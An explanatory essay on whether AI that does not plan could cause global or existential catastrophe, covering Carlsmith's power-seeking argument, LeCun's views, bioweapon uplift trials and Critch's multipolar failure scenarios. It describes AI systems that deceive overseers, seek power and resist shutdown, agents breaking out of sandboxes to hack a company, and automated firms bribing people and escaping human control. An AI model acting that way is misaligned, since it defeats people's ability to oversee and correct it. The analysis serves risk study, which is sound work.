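# Can AI that does not plan still cause a global or existential catastrophe?

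## What does it mean for an AI not to plan, and why might planning seem necessary?

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems will help cause millions of deaths, or harm on that scale, or harm from which humanity could never recover. The best-known argument for taking this risk seriously is about machines that plan. A capable enough machine might work out that power over people would serve its goals, take that power, and resist any attempt to take it back. Some sceptics reply that today's systems cannot plan, so nobody needs to fear them. If planning is necessary for a catastrophe, there is no danger of this size until planning systems exist, and regulators can leave every other kind of AI alone. But regulators who watch only for planning systems will miss some of the danger if planning is not necessary, possibly including the earliest part.

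### Two grades of catastrophe

A global catastrophe is harm on the scale of millions of deaths or more, from which humanity could still recover. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future.

The number of deaths does not by itself separate a global catastrophe from an existential one. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) estimates that the Black Death killed some 200 million people, the equivalent of four billion today. The survivors' descendants recovered, but a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might kill far fewer people and still be existential; the paper puts a permanent dystopia in the same class as extinction. An argument that AI could contribute to the deaths of ten million people is therefore only a small part of the case for an existential risk, which must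 also explain why the survivors could not rebuild.

### Planning, and doing without it

Planning means using a model of the world to predict where possible actions lead, and choosing among them to achieve an objective. For example, a phone's route-finder uses a map with travel times as its model, and its objective is an early arrival. Given a destination, it lists candidate routes, adds up the predicted minutes along each, and outputs the route with the lowest total.

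Another program could give the same directions without a map. Engineers could train it on millions of taxi journeys to go straight from a junction and destination to the turn that drivers usually took. On an ordinary day the two programs might agree at every junction, but they would give different directions after a bridge closed. Once someone deleted the bridge from the map, the route-finder would avoid it the next time it compared routes, while the taxi imitator would keep directing cars to the closed bridge until someone retrained it.

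Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who now chairs the start-up AMI Labs, draws the same distinction in *World Models*, the slides of an April 2026 lecture (LeCun, 2026). He contrasts agents that map a state of the world to an action with agents that use a world model to search for actions. The mapping agent computes a = g(s), where s is the present state, a is the action, and g is the function produced by training. The planning agent has a model f(s, a) that predicts the next state. It considers sequences of actions, applies f step by step along each, and picks the sequence whose predicted outcome scores best on the objective.

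That criterion concerns a system's internal workings. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed a looser one in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He counts a system as planning if what it does is close enough to this procedure that people can predict its behaviour by assuming it has objectives and a model of the world. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, meets this criterion, as do various self-driving cars, but thermostats and forest fires do not. Carlsmith left open whether GPT-3, a text-predicting model from 2020, plans, because such a model might plan internally without this being clear from its text.

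He distinguishes planning from writing a plan. A language model that completes the sentence "The following is an excellent business plan" has written a plan without choosing its words to bring about some result. He also points out that parts that do not plan can make up a system that does. One program might propose strategies for a company, another predict their earnings, a third predict whether human judges would find them legal, and a fourth divide the winning strategy into tasks. None of the four chooses its output to enrich the company, but the combined system plans. The claim that an AI cannot plan must therefore cover the whole system in use, including any software around the model.

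### Why power-seeking seems to need a planner

Carlsmith's argument concerns systems with three properties. They have *advanced capability*, meaning that they outperform the best humans at tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. They engage in *agentic planning*, his term for planning as defined above. They also have *strategic awareness*, meaning that the models they plan with represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining or keeping power over people. Such a system could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it tried to stop people switching it off, and it would use that prediction in its plans.

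The argument is that power (money, computing resources, influence, continued operation) is useful for almost any objective. A planner picks actions by their predicted results, so if its model of the world covers power, some of the plans that score best will involve gaining or keeping power. If its objective also differs from what its designers intended, it has a reason to seek power they did not want it to have, and to hide this or resist correction. With enough capability, it may succeed. Carlsmith adds that companies will have strong incentives to build such systems and will find it hard to get the objectives right. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe by this route before 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%.

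The argument fails if any of the three properties is missing. A system without advanced capability may try to gain power, but people can stop it. A planner without strategic awareness cannot find plans for gaining power. AlphaGo, for example, looks many moves ahead, but it models only the Go board, so it cannot evaluate a plan that includes acquiring a data centre. A system that does not plan does not choose actions by predicting their later benefits, so the usefulness of power does not affect what it does.

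This last step is a little less secure than it looks. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. The hiders earned reward for staying unseen and the seekers for seeing them. Neither team earned anything for touching the blocks and ramps around them, yet both learned to take control of them, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away before the seekers could reach them. Carlsmith grants that it is unclear how much planning the agents did. Trial and error may simply have taught them a habit of seizing useful objects, so training can produce something like resource-seeking without foresight. But such a habit should be most reliable in situations like those of its training. The argument is frightening because of planners, which can find a new route to power in a situation they have never met, against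 people who are changing their defences.

A system can also plan badly without seeking power. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid and, because its objectives are faulty, sends electricity to only one of two towns during certain storms. People in the other town may suffer badly, but the system does not hack into more computers or resist the engineers who come to fix it, and it does not threaten the whole human future.

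The main reason to think planning is necessary is that harm from an AI that does not plan seems easier to contain. Fallout from a nuclear accident is hard to clean up, but it does not act to prevent the clean-up. An AI that does not try to keep its power leaves people free to notice the harm, switch the system off and repair the damage. Carlsmith finds it "much harder to see" how such a failure could reach existential scale. Anyone who thinks an AI could cause a catastrophe without seeking power has to explain what else would stop people from correcting the problem.

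He does not rule out other causes of catastrophe. His comparison covers *unintended* behaviour by AI systems and excludes a person who deliberately uses an obedient system to kill. He says his version of the worry is "not the only version", and his probabilities apply to that version alone.

### What LeCun denies, and on what grounds

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, learn by predicting the next word of a text. In January 2024 LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told TIME that they "can't plan anything other than things they've been trained on". A New York Times article of January 2026, reprinted by DT Next as *An AI pioneer warns the tech ‘herd’ is marching*, reports a stronger claim from him, that LLMs "absolutely cannot" plan what they are going to do and are no path "to superintelligence or even human-level intelligence".

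LeCun allows an exception for systems that generate many candidate chains of reasoning and use a separate network to pick the best. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he calls this a very primitive form of search and no longer counts such systems as pure LLMs. Rayan Krishnan, whose company Vals AI tests new models, made a similar point against him in the DT Next article, saying that models can now try many options before settling on an answer. Part of the dispute is therefore about what to call current systems, and the claim that LLMs cannot plan applies to fewer of the products in use than it seems to.

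LeCun's reasons for dismissing the danger mostly do not depend on the machines' inability to plan. When TIME asked why he called existential risk "preposterous", he gave reasons that would apply equally to AI that plans. He said that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, which evolution gave to humans as social animals, and that people will set the machines' goals. He also said that well-behaved AI will defeat badly behaved AI, as police and armies deal with human offenders, and that engineers will build powerful systems gradually, adding safeguards as they go. He came closest to arguing from AI's present weakness in Seoul in October 2026, when he said that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity, according to the Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He then went on to argue there, too, that progress will be gradual.

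LeCun has "no question" that machines will eventually surpass humans, and AMI Labs exists to build systems that plan. He thinks planning makes a machine safer. He told an audience at Brown University that an agent that acts without being able to predict the outcome "might be dangerous" (*In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). At the Seoul event, he asked how anyone could make sure that a system would act safely without the ability to predict outcomes (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). His design gives the planner guardrail objectives alongside its task. Before acting, the system checks each predicted step against the guardrails and discards any plan that would break one. In an earlier interview, TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he proposed hard-wiring these objectives so that the system cannot produce an output that violates them. He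 says in LeCun and Manyika that even when AI is smarter than its users, "we will still be their boss".

The scheme works only if the guardrails cover what people would object to and the world model predicts violations correctly. Carlsmith doubts that designers can specify objectives that well, so he and LeCun disagree less about what planning is than about how well people can direct it. LeCun himself called the safety of superintelligent systems a complicated engineering problem that nobody had begun to solve, because no good design existed.

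His answer on misuse does depend on what AI systems can do, though hardly on whether they plan. In 2024 he told TIME that models which repeat public information give would-be makers of bioweapons nothing new, but that "future systems are a different story". For those future systems, he relies on defenders staying ahead.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

By late 2026 leading models work as agents, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In July OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without a person directing them. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun blamed "leaky" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents, and said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He may be right about the fault, but agents can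 plan in pursuit of an objective someone else gave them. Breaking into another organisation's computers usually takes a chain of steps, each taken because it makes later ones possible. By Carlsmith's looser standard that looks like planning, whatever mechanism produces it. "AI that does not plan" therefore no longer describes the most advanced models well. It now describes narrow tools, such as programs that translate or classify proteins, and some uses of general models, such as answering a single question.

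People who say that catastrophe does not need a planning AI may therefore mean any of three things:

- **The AI cannot plan.** This is a claim about what the system can do.
- **The AI plans but does not seek power.** The faulty grid controller is an example, and so is an agent that carries out its owner's instructions and stops when told.
- **Nobody plans the catastrophe.** This concerns the event, and covers the people involved as well as the machines.

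Whether an AI plans and whether anyone planned the catastrophe are separate questions, and almost any combination of answers is possible. A terrorist could plan to kill people and design the poison with a narrow chemistry program that cannot plan. If a thousand companies each ran an obedient planning agent, their combined decisions could wreck something everyone depends on without anyone having planned it. Evidence that a simple tool can help a poisoner is not evidence that the thousand companies are a danger, or vice versa.

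### Where the cause lies

Hendrycks and colleagues, of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, sort catastrophic risks by their source. *Malicious use* is intentional. People use AI to cause mass harm, and engineered pandemics are the leading example. An *AI race* is structural. Competition pushes companies and armies to deploy unsafe systems or hand over control to them, although this is in no one's interest. *Organisational risks* are accidental, like Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. A laboratory with a poor safety culture might leak a dangerous system or let someone steal it. People fail to control *rogue AIs* because these systems pursue a flawed objective to extremes, drift from their original goals, deceive their overseers or seek power.

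Carlsmith's argument belongs to the category of rogue AIs, the only one that locates the cause of catastrophe in the AI itself. The other three locate it in people's intentions, their rivalry, or the way they run their institutions. These three can still involve AIs that plan, since malicious use includes deliberately releasing autonomous agents, and a race may end with planning systems in command of weapons. The classification is meant to identify what could go wrong and does not assign probabilities, though Hendrycks and colleagues say that some of their scenarios are much less likely than others. It also suggests where to look for an answer to the point about containment, because even if an AI never resists correction, its owner may resist, or competition may make the owner unwilling to switch it off.

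## Can an AI with no plans of its own help someone cause mass death?

In the misuse argument, a person who wants to kill on a large scale works out the plan and uses an AI system for the skills they lack. The AI need not have goals or look further ahead than its next answer. The added danger depends on uplift, which is how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the tools they already have.

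Some people want to cause mass death. In 1995, five members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released poison on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800. The cult's motive, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, was to bring about the end of the world, but it had nowhere near the means to do so.

### The argument from numbers

Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about engineered pandemics, because a pathogen, unlike a poison, spreads by itself. Omicron, a variant of the COVID-19 virus, infected about a quarter of Americans and half of Europeans within 100 days of its detection. They cite an earlier estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to technology to create new pathogens. They argue that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to the number of such people, so if AI assistants made that number a thousand times larger, the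 risk would also be a thousand times larger.

Suppose, as an invented example, that one capable person in a million would attempt an attack in a given year. With 30,000 capable people, the expected number of attackers is 0.03 a year, or about one every 33 years. If the number of capable people grew a thousandfold, to 30 million, there would be 30 attackers a year. If some practical step in carrying out the attack, one that AI does not make easier, stopped 99% of them, 0.3 a year would remain, or about one every three years.

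The proportionality still holds with the practical step included, because that step would also have cut the original 0.03 to 0.0003. But the step greatly affects how worried we should be, and the answer changes again if AI helps with it too. The proportionality assumes that the newly capable people are as willing to attack as those who were already capable, and that the practical step stops them no more often. Both assumptions are doubtful. The thousandfold increase is also an assumption, and experiments can test it more directly than the others.

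### Programs that only design

A 2022 experiment described by Hendrycks and colleagues is the clearest example of dangerous help from an AI that does not plan. Researchers had a drug-design model that generated molecules and scored them, with a penalty for toxicity. They changed the penalty to a reward, and within six hours the model had proposed 40,000 candidate toxic molecules, some of them known weapons and others new.

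The model searched for molecules with high scores, but this was not planning, because it predicted only the molecules' properties. It had no representation of what would happen once somebody made one, so it could not choose a molecule for the sake of any later event. The harmful aim came entirely from the researchers' change to the score. The researchers made none of the molecules, so the experiment does not show how many would have been as poisonous as predicted, or how many a chemist could have made.

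Biologists now have protein language models, which learn from the sequences of natural proteins, much as chatbots learn from text, and propose new ones. Genome models do the same with DNA. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), chatbots mainly reduce the knowledge needed to do things that experts can already do, while these design tools might enable experts to do something new, such as giving a pathogen properties chosen in advance.

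It is less clear how well the design tools work. *AI for Biologists* (2026), a review, cites Talpir and Fleishman's finding that simple baselines rival protein language models on some design tasks. Someone must also make each design in a laboratory and test whether it behaves as predicted. For now, these tools will probably help trained people with equipment far more than anyone else. They could make an attack worse without adding many people to the 30,000.

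### What language models add for novices

General language models are more likely to increase the number of capable people, because anyone can ask them questions. They help novices a lot with computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some participants had only the internet, while others could also use several leading models of 2025. Those with the models were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts without AI had attempted four of the problem sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three. Zhang and colleagues also report that the best model outscored 94% of expert virologists on a test of virology troubleshooting, even on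 questions in the experts' own specialities.

Laboratory work has given a different result. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. For eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory on five tasks that together modelled making a virus. All had the internet, and about half also had the leading models of the time, without the usual safety filters. Assessors judged the samples without knowing which group they came from. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

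That is weak evidence that AI gave no help. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further through the steps of each. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical one by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore likely and a very large one unlikely, at least for those models and users. The trial also left out some of the difficulties a real attacker would face, because it supplied the materials and laboratory and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into a single project.

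A model can beat virologists on a test and still do little for a beginner in the laboratory, for several reasons. Experts write the test questions, so the hard part of knowing what to ask is already done. A novice may not know what to ask next or notice that an answer is wrong, and on one task the models often gave wrong details. Laboratory work also takes some manual and visual skill. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because a video shows what a technique looks like. Finally, a project succeeds only if every necessary step does. If a beginner has a 50% chance of finding the right instructions and a 5% chance of carrying them out, perfect instructions raise the chance of success only from 2.5% to 5%.

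Even in tasks done at a computer, the user can limit the result. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often did better than novices working with models. The gap between test results and laboratory results may therefore narrow as people learn to use the systems, or as automated equipment takes over the handwork. Neither study measured how much AI helps trained biologists in a laboratory. They start closer to success, so a smaller uplift might be enough.

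### What developers have concluded

Newer models are much more capable than those in either study, but there is less good evidence about what they add. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, still describes the laboratory findings as mixed and suggests that uplift may be substantially greater for digital work. In November, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) described a trial in which novices had five hours to write a laboratory plan with help from either the company's new model or a rival model that was already available. The trial was too small to produce statistically significant results, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection has started laboratory trials for its more capable models.

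*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares earlier trials by the developers themselves, whose results also conflicted. In 2024 OpenAI tested 50 experts and 50 students and found at most a mild uplift, which was not statistically significant. A laboratory trial by Anthropic in 2025, with only eight people, found no evidence of uplift. In another trial, participants with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without it.

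The companies have mostly responded to this uncertainty with caution. OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In 2025 OpenAI gave a version of GPT-5 that rating, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition. By July 2026 it was treating all three GPT-5.6 models as High. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk biology tasks. In the launch post, Anthropic (2026) made a stronger claim than OpenAI had in 2025, writing that the biology capabilities of models in this class "pose a substantial risk of uplift".

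These ratings are decisions about precautions, so they are poor evidence of how many people could now make a weapon. That number also depends on the models' safeguards, which let some dangerous requests through. The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, by the biosecurity group SecureBio, found that one of the new models refused many high-risk requests but by no means all.

### From skill to risk

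Turning uplift into a probability of catastrophe takes judgement, and researchers have tried it in three studies. In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reported the views of 46 experts and 22 skilled generalist forecasters. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of the trial by Hong and colleagues and then to estimate the danger. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Luca Righetti of the research organisation GovAI modelled attacks by individuals or very small groups.

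| Forecast by | Assumed change | Yearly risk before | Yearly risk after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI enables half of non-experts to make a dangerous virus | 0.3% | 1.25% |
| Parry and colleagues | 25% of novices with AI complete the core laboratory tasks, against 5% without | 0.3% | 0.7% |
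| Righetti | AI enables a further 10% of science graduates to make a virus, and helps with planning | 0.15% | 1.0% |

The first two sets of forecasts are medians for a human-caused outbreak that kills at least 100,000 people, though Parry and colleagues also counted one that costs a trillion dollars. Righetti's figures are his own estimates for an epidemic started by a lone attacker. His 90% range for the last figure is 0.15% to 13%.

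These forecasters all expect risk to rise less than proportionally with skill. Parry's panel estimates that a fivefold uplift in the laboratory only about doubles the risk, perhaps because their baseline includes laboratory accidents, which have little to do with novices. In Righetti's model, AI multiplies the number of people able to carry out such an attack by eleven, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk rises only sevenfold because the newly enabled people are less likely to try. He assumes that about 0.3 in a million biologists with laboratory doctorates would try to make a virus in a given year, and a far smaller share of the science graduates whom AI would newly enable. Hendrycks and colleagues are right that risk rises with skill, but "proportional" overstates how much.

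The forecasts are shaky in other ways. Most of the institute's experts did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but testing soon found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Taken at face value, their conditional forecast then implied a yearly risk near 1.5%. Yet Parry's panel, a different group asked later that year, first estimated 0.3%, then lowered its estimate to 0.2% after learning that AI had not helped the novices complete the core tasks. People seem to give more weight to laboratory results than to test scores, which is reasonable, but one new trial could therefore change the forecasts a lot.

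Safeguards may matter as much as skill. The institute's experts thought the 1.25% risk would drop back to 0.4% if developers made their models harder to trick and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts put the chance of catastrophic outcomes from weapons and cyberattacks above 10% even with practical mitigations, but that category includes much more than pandemics.

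### Is the attacker the planner?

A defender of the planning argument can reply that this scenario does contain a planner. The attacker pursues an objective, predicts consequences and understands power, and the AI adds advanced capability, so together they have all three of Carlsmith's properties. That is true. The attacker might use an AI that cannot plan, like the 2022 drug-design program, or an obedient modern agent that plans but does not seek power. In both cases the attacker would have planned the catastrophe, so misuse cannot show that a catastrophe can happen without a planner.

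Misuse and power-seeking AI call for different kinds of prevention. Much of the work on power-seeking aims at intent alignment, which means that an AI system tries to do what its user or owner wants. But an intent-aligned system with no other limits on its behavior would help the attacker. Preventing misuse depends more on controlling access, screening orders and ordinary police work.

Misuse should also be easier to detect than deception by an AI. An attacker has to buy things, perhaps recruit people, and send requests that a developer can monitor, whereas a deceptive AI might hide its purposes in computations that nobody can read. Much of this advantage disappears if the attacker runs a downloaded model on a private computer.

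The last difference is scale. One person can direct only so many AI systems at once, and autonomous agents would have no such limit. This limit somewhat reduces the danger from cyberattacks or propaganda, which need continual direction, but it does little to reduce the danger from a pandemic, because a pathogen multiplies without anyone directing it.

### Mass death and extinction

Righetti's central estimate is that an epidemic of this kind would kill 2.5 million people, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. That would be a global catastrophe, but more than 99.9% of humanity would survive. Hendrycks and colleagues make the much stronger claim that engineered pandemics could be an existential threat.

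Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, tested the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They looked for counterexamples in nuclear war, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate, and Vermeer gives the results in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025). Launching all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors who could rebuild. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. The team thought a combination of pathogens could kill nearly everyone it reached, but something would still have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves. Industrial production of extremely powerful greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable,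 if the producers could hide a huge operation from the rest of the world.

Vermeer thinks none of this could happen by accident. To cause extinction, an AI would need to have that objective, control the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep going after its human supporters were gone. An AI that met all four requirements would be a planner with strategic awareness. Human attackers could supply the objective, and perhaps the control and secrecy. They would struggle with the last requirement because they would depend on the same collapsing society as their victims, and a tool that waits for instructions could not continue without them. If RAND's analysis is right, an AI without plans of its own would not be enough for attackers to cause extinction.

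But an existential catastrophe can happen without extinction, as the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, argued in its reply, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. Conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people. The Observatory was mainly concerned with an AI taking control, but people with powerful AI tools might do so in the same way.

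The occupation of the Netherlands ended after five years because the occupiers had enemies elsewhere who could defeat them. For such a takeover to be existential, the victors would have to leave no such enemies and prevent new ones from forming for as long as humanity lasted. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI could help prevent new opposition through censorship and mass surveillance. A program that recognises faces or flags disloyal messages does not need to plan, so this is the most credible way for misuse of a simple tool to contribute to an existential catastrophe. But the claim is supported only by an argument about what governments might do, with no evidence comparable to the laboratory trials.

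## Can many AI systems cause a catastrophe that none of them plans?

Andrew Critch, a mathematician at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, worries more about disasters that no person or machine sets out to cause than about deliberate ones. He described several in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). A "multipolar" world has several powerful actors. "Robust agent-agnostic process" is Critch's term for a process that keeps running no matter which agents carry out its steps.

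Critch gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one walker gets distracted, the others carry on and that walker catches up. It is agent-agnostic because the people leading the way can swap places with those behind without changing where the group ends up. Critch adds that someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to talk the whole group out of going than to stop that friend alone.

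A process this stable probably has a control loop, meaning a mechanism that corrects departures from its course. Critch thinks competition does this in the economy. Suppose a company refuses to automate because its managers think the software is unsafe. If automation cuts costs, rivals will undercut the company until it copies them or shrinks. Either way, automated companies end up doing more of the work, so persuading one company not to automate, or closing one down, changes little. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, explains that the structure of the market and roles such as producer and consumer account for the outcome better than any particular firm's choices. Other researchers call this structural risk, meaning risk that comes from the incentives and relations among actors and doesn't require malice or a faulty machine.

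### The Production Web

Critch's main story begins with software that combines language processing and planning. Companies buy it as a management assistant and find that it can replace most of their managers. Companies that hold back fall behind. Automated companies in construction, materials and utilities trade with one another, and new manufacturers use robots to build almost anything. Eventually this "production web" needs nothing from companies outside it. One company in the web adapts the assistant to do engineering, including upgrading the assistant itself. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced nearly all the workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

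Goods are so cheap that few people object. The companies stop using banks, which are too slow for them, and regulators lose the records they relied on. Antitrust law does not help because it targets harm to consumers, who are doing well. Even the companies' boards cannot tell whether the machines are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone understands that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the factories and cannot shut them down. Production then gradually uses up or ruins the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines do not.

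Critch retells the story with different agents taking the steps. In one version, software replaces engineers first and managers later. In another, the banks automate and keep the companies as customers. Regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom, and stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence. In every version, automation grows, human control shrinks and people die out. Critch concludes that someone who has identified the control loop can predict the direction of events without knowing their order.

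That conclusion depends on competition being as strong as Critch assumes. One reader, who considered the post among the most important on the subject, objected that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers can rebel. The retellings are also not evidence that the ending is likely, because Critch wrote them all to end the same way.

### The Flash War

In Critch's other main story, two countries build AI to watch each other's weapons, and each threatens to answer any attack with annihilation. In one version the machines retaliate on their own, and in the other, officers watch the system's output under public orders to retaliate. A system malfunctions and falsely reports an attack, and the resulting war kills everyone. Critch argues that the mutual threats are as much a cause of the war as the malfunction, though it is still fair to call the war an accident, because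 a more reliable detector would make it less likely.

Something close to the second version nearly happened in 1983, when a Soviet warning system falsely indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Protocol required Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, to report the alarm to his superiors. Luisa Rodriguez writes that doing so would almost certainly have led to a retaliatory strike. Petrov did not report it, because he reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. His superiors might also have doubted the alarm, so nobody can know how close the war was. But the safeguard that worked was an officer willing to disobey, and Critch's first version doesn't include one.

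The claim that everyone dies is harder to defend. If the RAND team is right about nuclear war, a nuclear Flash War would be a global catastrophe but probably not an existential one. Critch's scenario could also include fleets of autonomous weapons, which might keep hunting survivors, but he does not explain how they would reach everyone.

### Taking planning out of the stories

The Flash War could happen with AI that does not plan. The detector only has to classify signals as an attack or not, and the response can be a fixed rule to launch whenever it detects an attack. Neither part predicts what the launch will lead to. The governments that installed the system did plan, but their aim was to prevent a war. The story therefore supports two of the claims that people confuse with each other: that the AI need not be able to plan, and that nobody need plan the catastrophe.

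Without planning, the Production Web scenario could not get far. Software that could forecast sales but not choose actions by their predicted results would still need managers to decide what to buy, build and negotiate. As long as companies need those managers, they can notice what is going wrong and refuse to continue. The story therefore supports only the claim that nobody plans the outcome. A faster version, in which automated trading organisations take over the economy in little more than a year, does not clearly support even that claim. The organisations leak companies' secrets to gain bargaining power, give homeowners cars and yachts to discourage them from seeking regulation, and send armed drones to visit heads of state. Systems that do this are using strategic awareness to gain power, much as Carlsmith feared.

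Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, asked in 2021 what dangers AI poses without assuming that AI systems are autonomous agents with general capabilities. He identified four concerns: global totalitarianism, war between great powers, misuse, and harm to digital minds. He also considered the risk that a bug in a single AI running the electrical grid or the internet could cause a global catastrophe, but he expected ordinary precautions to deal with it because people already distrust AI. War fits Critch's argument best of the four concerns, but Ngo had little to add to what others had written about it.

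Ngo's post originally also discussed a slow catastrophe described by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Ngo removed it after Christiano explained that he had not meant it to be about narrow, non-agentic AI. His list now has nothing like the Production Web. Ngo treats extreme inequality mainly as a step towards totalitarianism, and thinks the poor can push the rich to share as long as they keep their political power.

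### Market programs that went wrong together

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares was briefly down by more than 9%, and much of the fall happened within a few minutes. American regulators later traced the crash to a program selling futures contracts worth $4.1 billion. The program was set to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast trading programs bought the contracts and traded them among themselves. This raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. An automatic safeguard then paused futures trading for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, which puts the losses at about $1 trillion, warns that interacting military systems could escalate in a similar way.

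The selling program had no model of how its sales would affect the market. It followed a rule that was harmless in normal trading but dangerous when other programs reacted to its sales.

Programs can also learn harmful behaviour from one another without planning. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested this with simulated sellers that used a method called Q-learning. Each program kept a table of scores for the prices it could charge, given the prices in the previous round. It tried different prices and adjusted the scores according to the profits that followed. The scores came to reflect long-run profit, but the program had no model for predicting what its customers or rival would do. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, without communicating or being told to collude, pairs of programs typically earned 70% to 90% of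 the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and then both gradually returned to the high price.

These cases show that the mechanism is real, but they are a long way from catastrophe. Customers who pay too much lose only money, and they can often shop elsewhere. The pricing programs also needed a very long time to learn in a market that stayed the same. The flash crash was fast, but the exchange had authority over every trader and could stop them all at once. Two hostile countries have no such authority above them, and nobody can undo a missile strike. These differences make war the most worrying case, although they also give governments a much stronger reason to be careful than traders had.

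### Races and accidents

Hendrycks and colleagues give reasons why governments might be less careful than they should be. AI speeds up combat, which makes it harder for people to follow. Commanders then hand over more decisions to AI, and combat speeds up again. Autonomous weapons also let leaders fight without losing their own soldiers, which removes one of the main restraints on going to war. If AI helps cyberattackers hide, the victim may retaliate against the wrong country. None of this requires anyone to want a large war, and a simple targeting or detection system could contribute to one without planning.

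Militaries have taken some steps in this direction. Hendrycks and colleagues report that in 2020 an AI beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights, and a drone in Libya probably attacked retreating forces without human oversight. Both examples concern individual weapons, and giving a machine authority over a nuclear arsenal would be a far larger step. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told Rodriguez that keeping human control over warfare is "absolutely essential".

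The evidence about companies comes mostly from older industries. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 Max, which Boeing hurried to market to compete with Airbus. A poorly tested flight-control system contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. The case is good evidence that competition can weaken safety, but regulators grounded the aircraft after the second crash. A corporate race would cause a catastrophe only if the first failure were enormous or the competitors were unable to stop after smaller ones.

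Their argument about organisational accidents makes an enormous first failure somewhat easier to imagine. They describe how OpenAI researchers accidentally reversed the sign of a reward while training a language model, which learned overnight to write the worst text it could. The result was embarrassing and easy to fix, but the same mistake would matter far more in a laboratory training a system to design pathogens.

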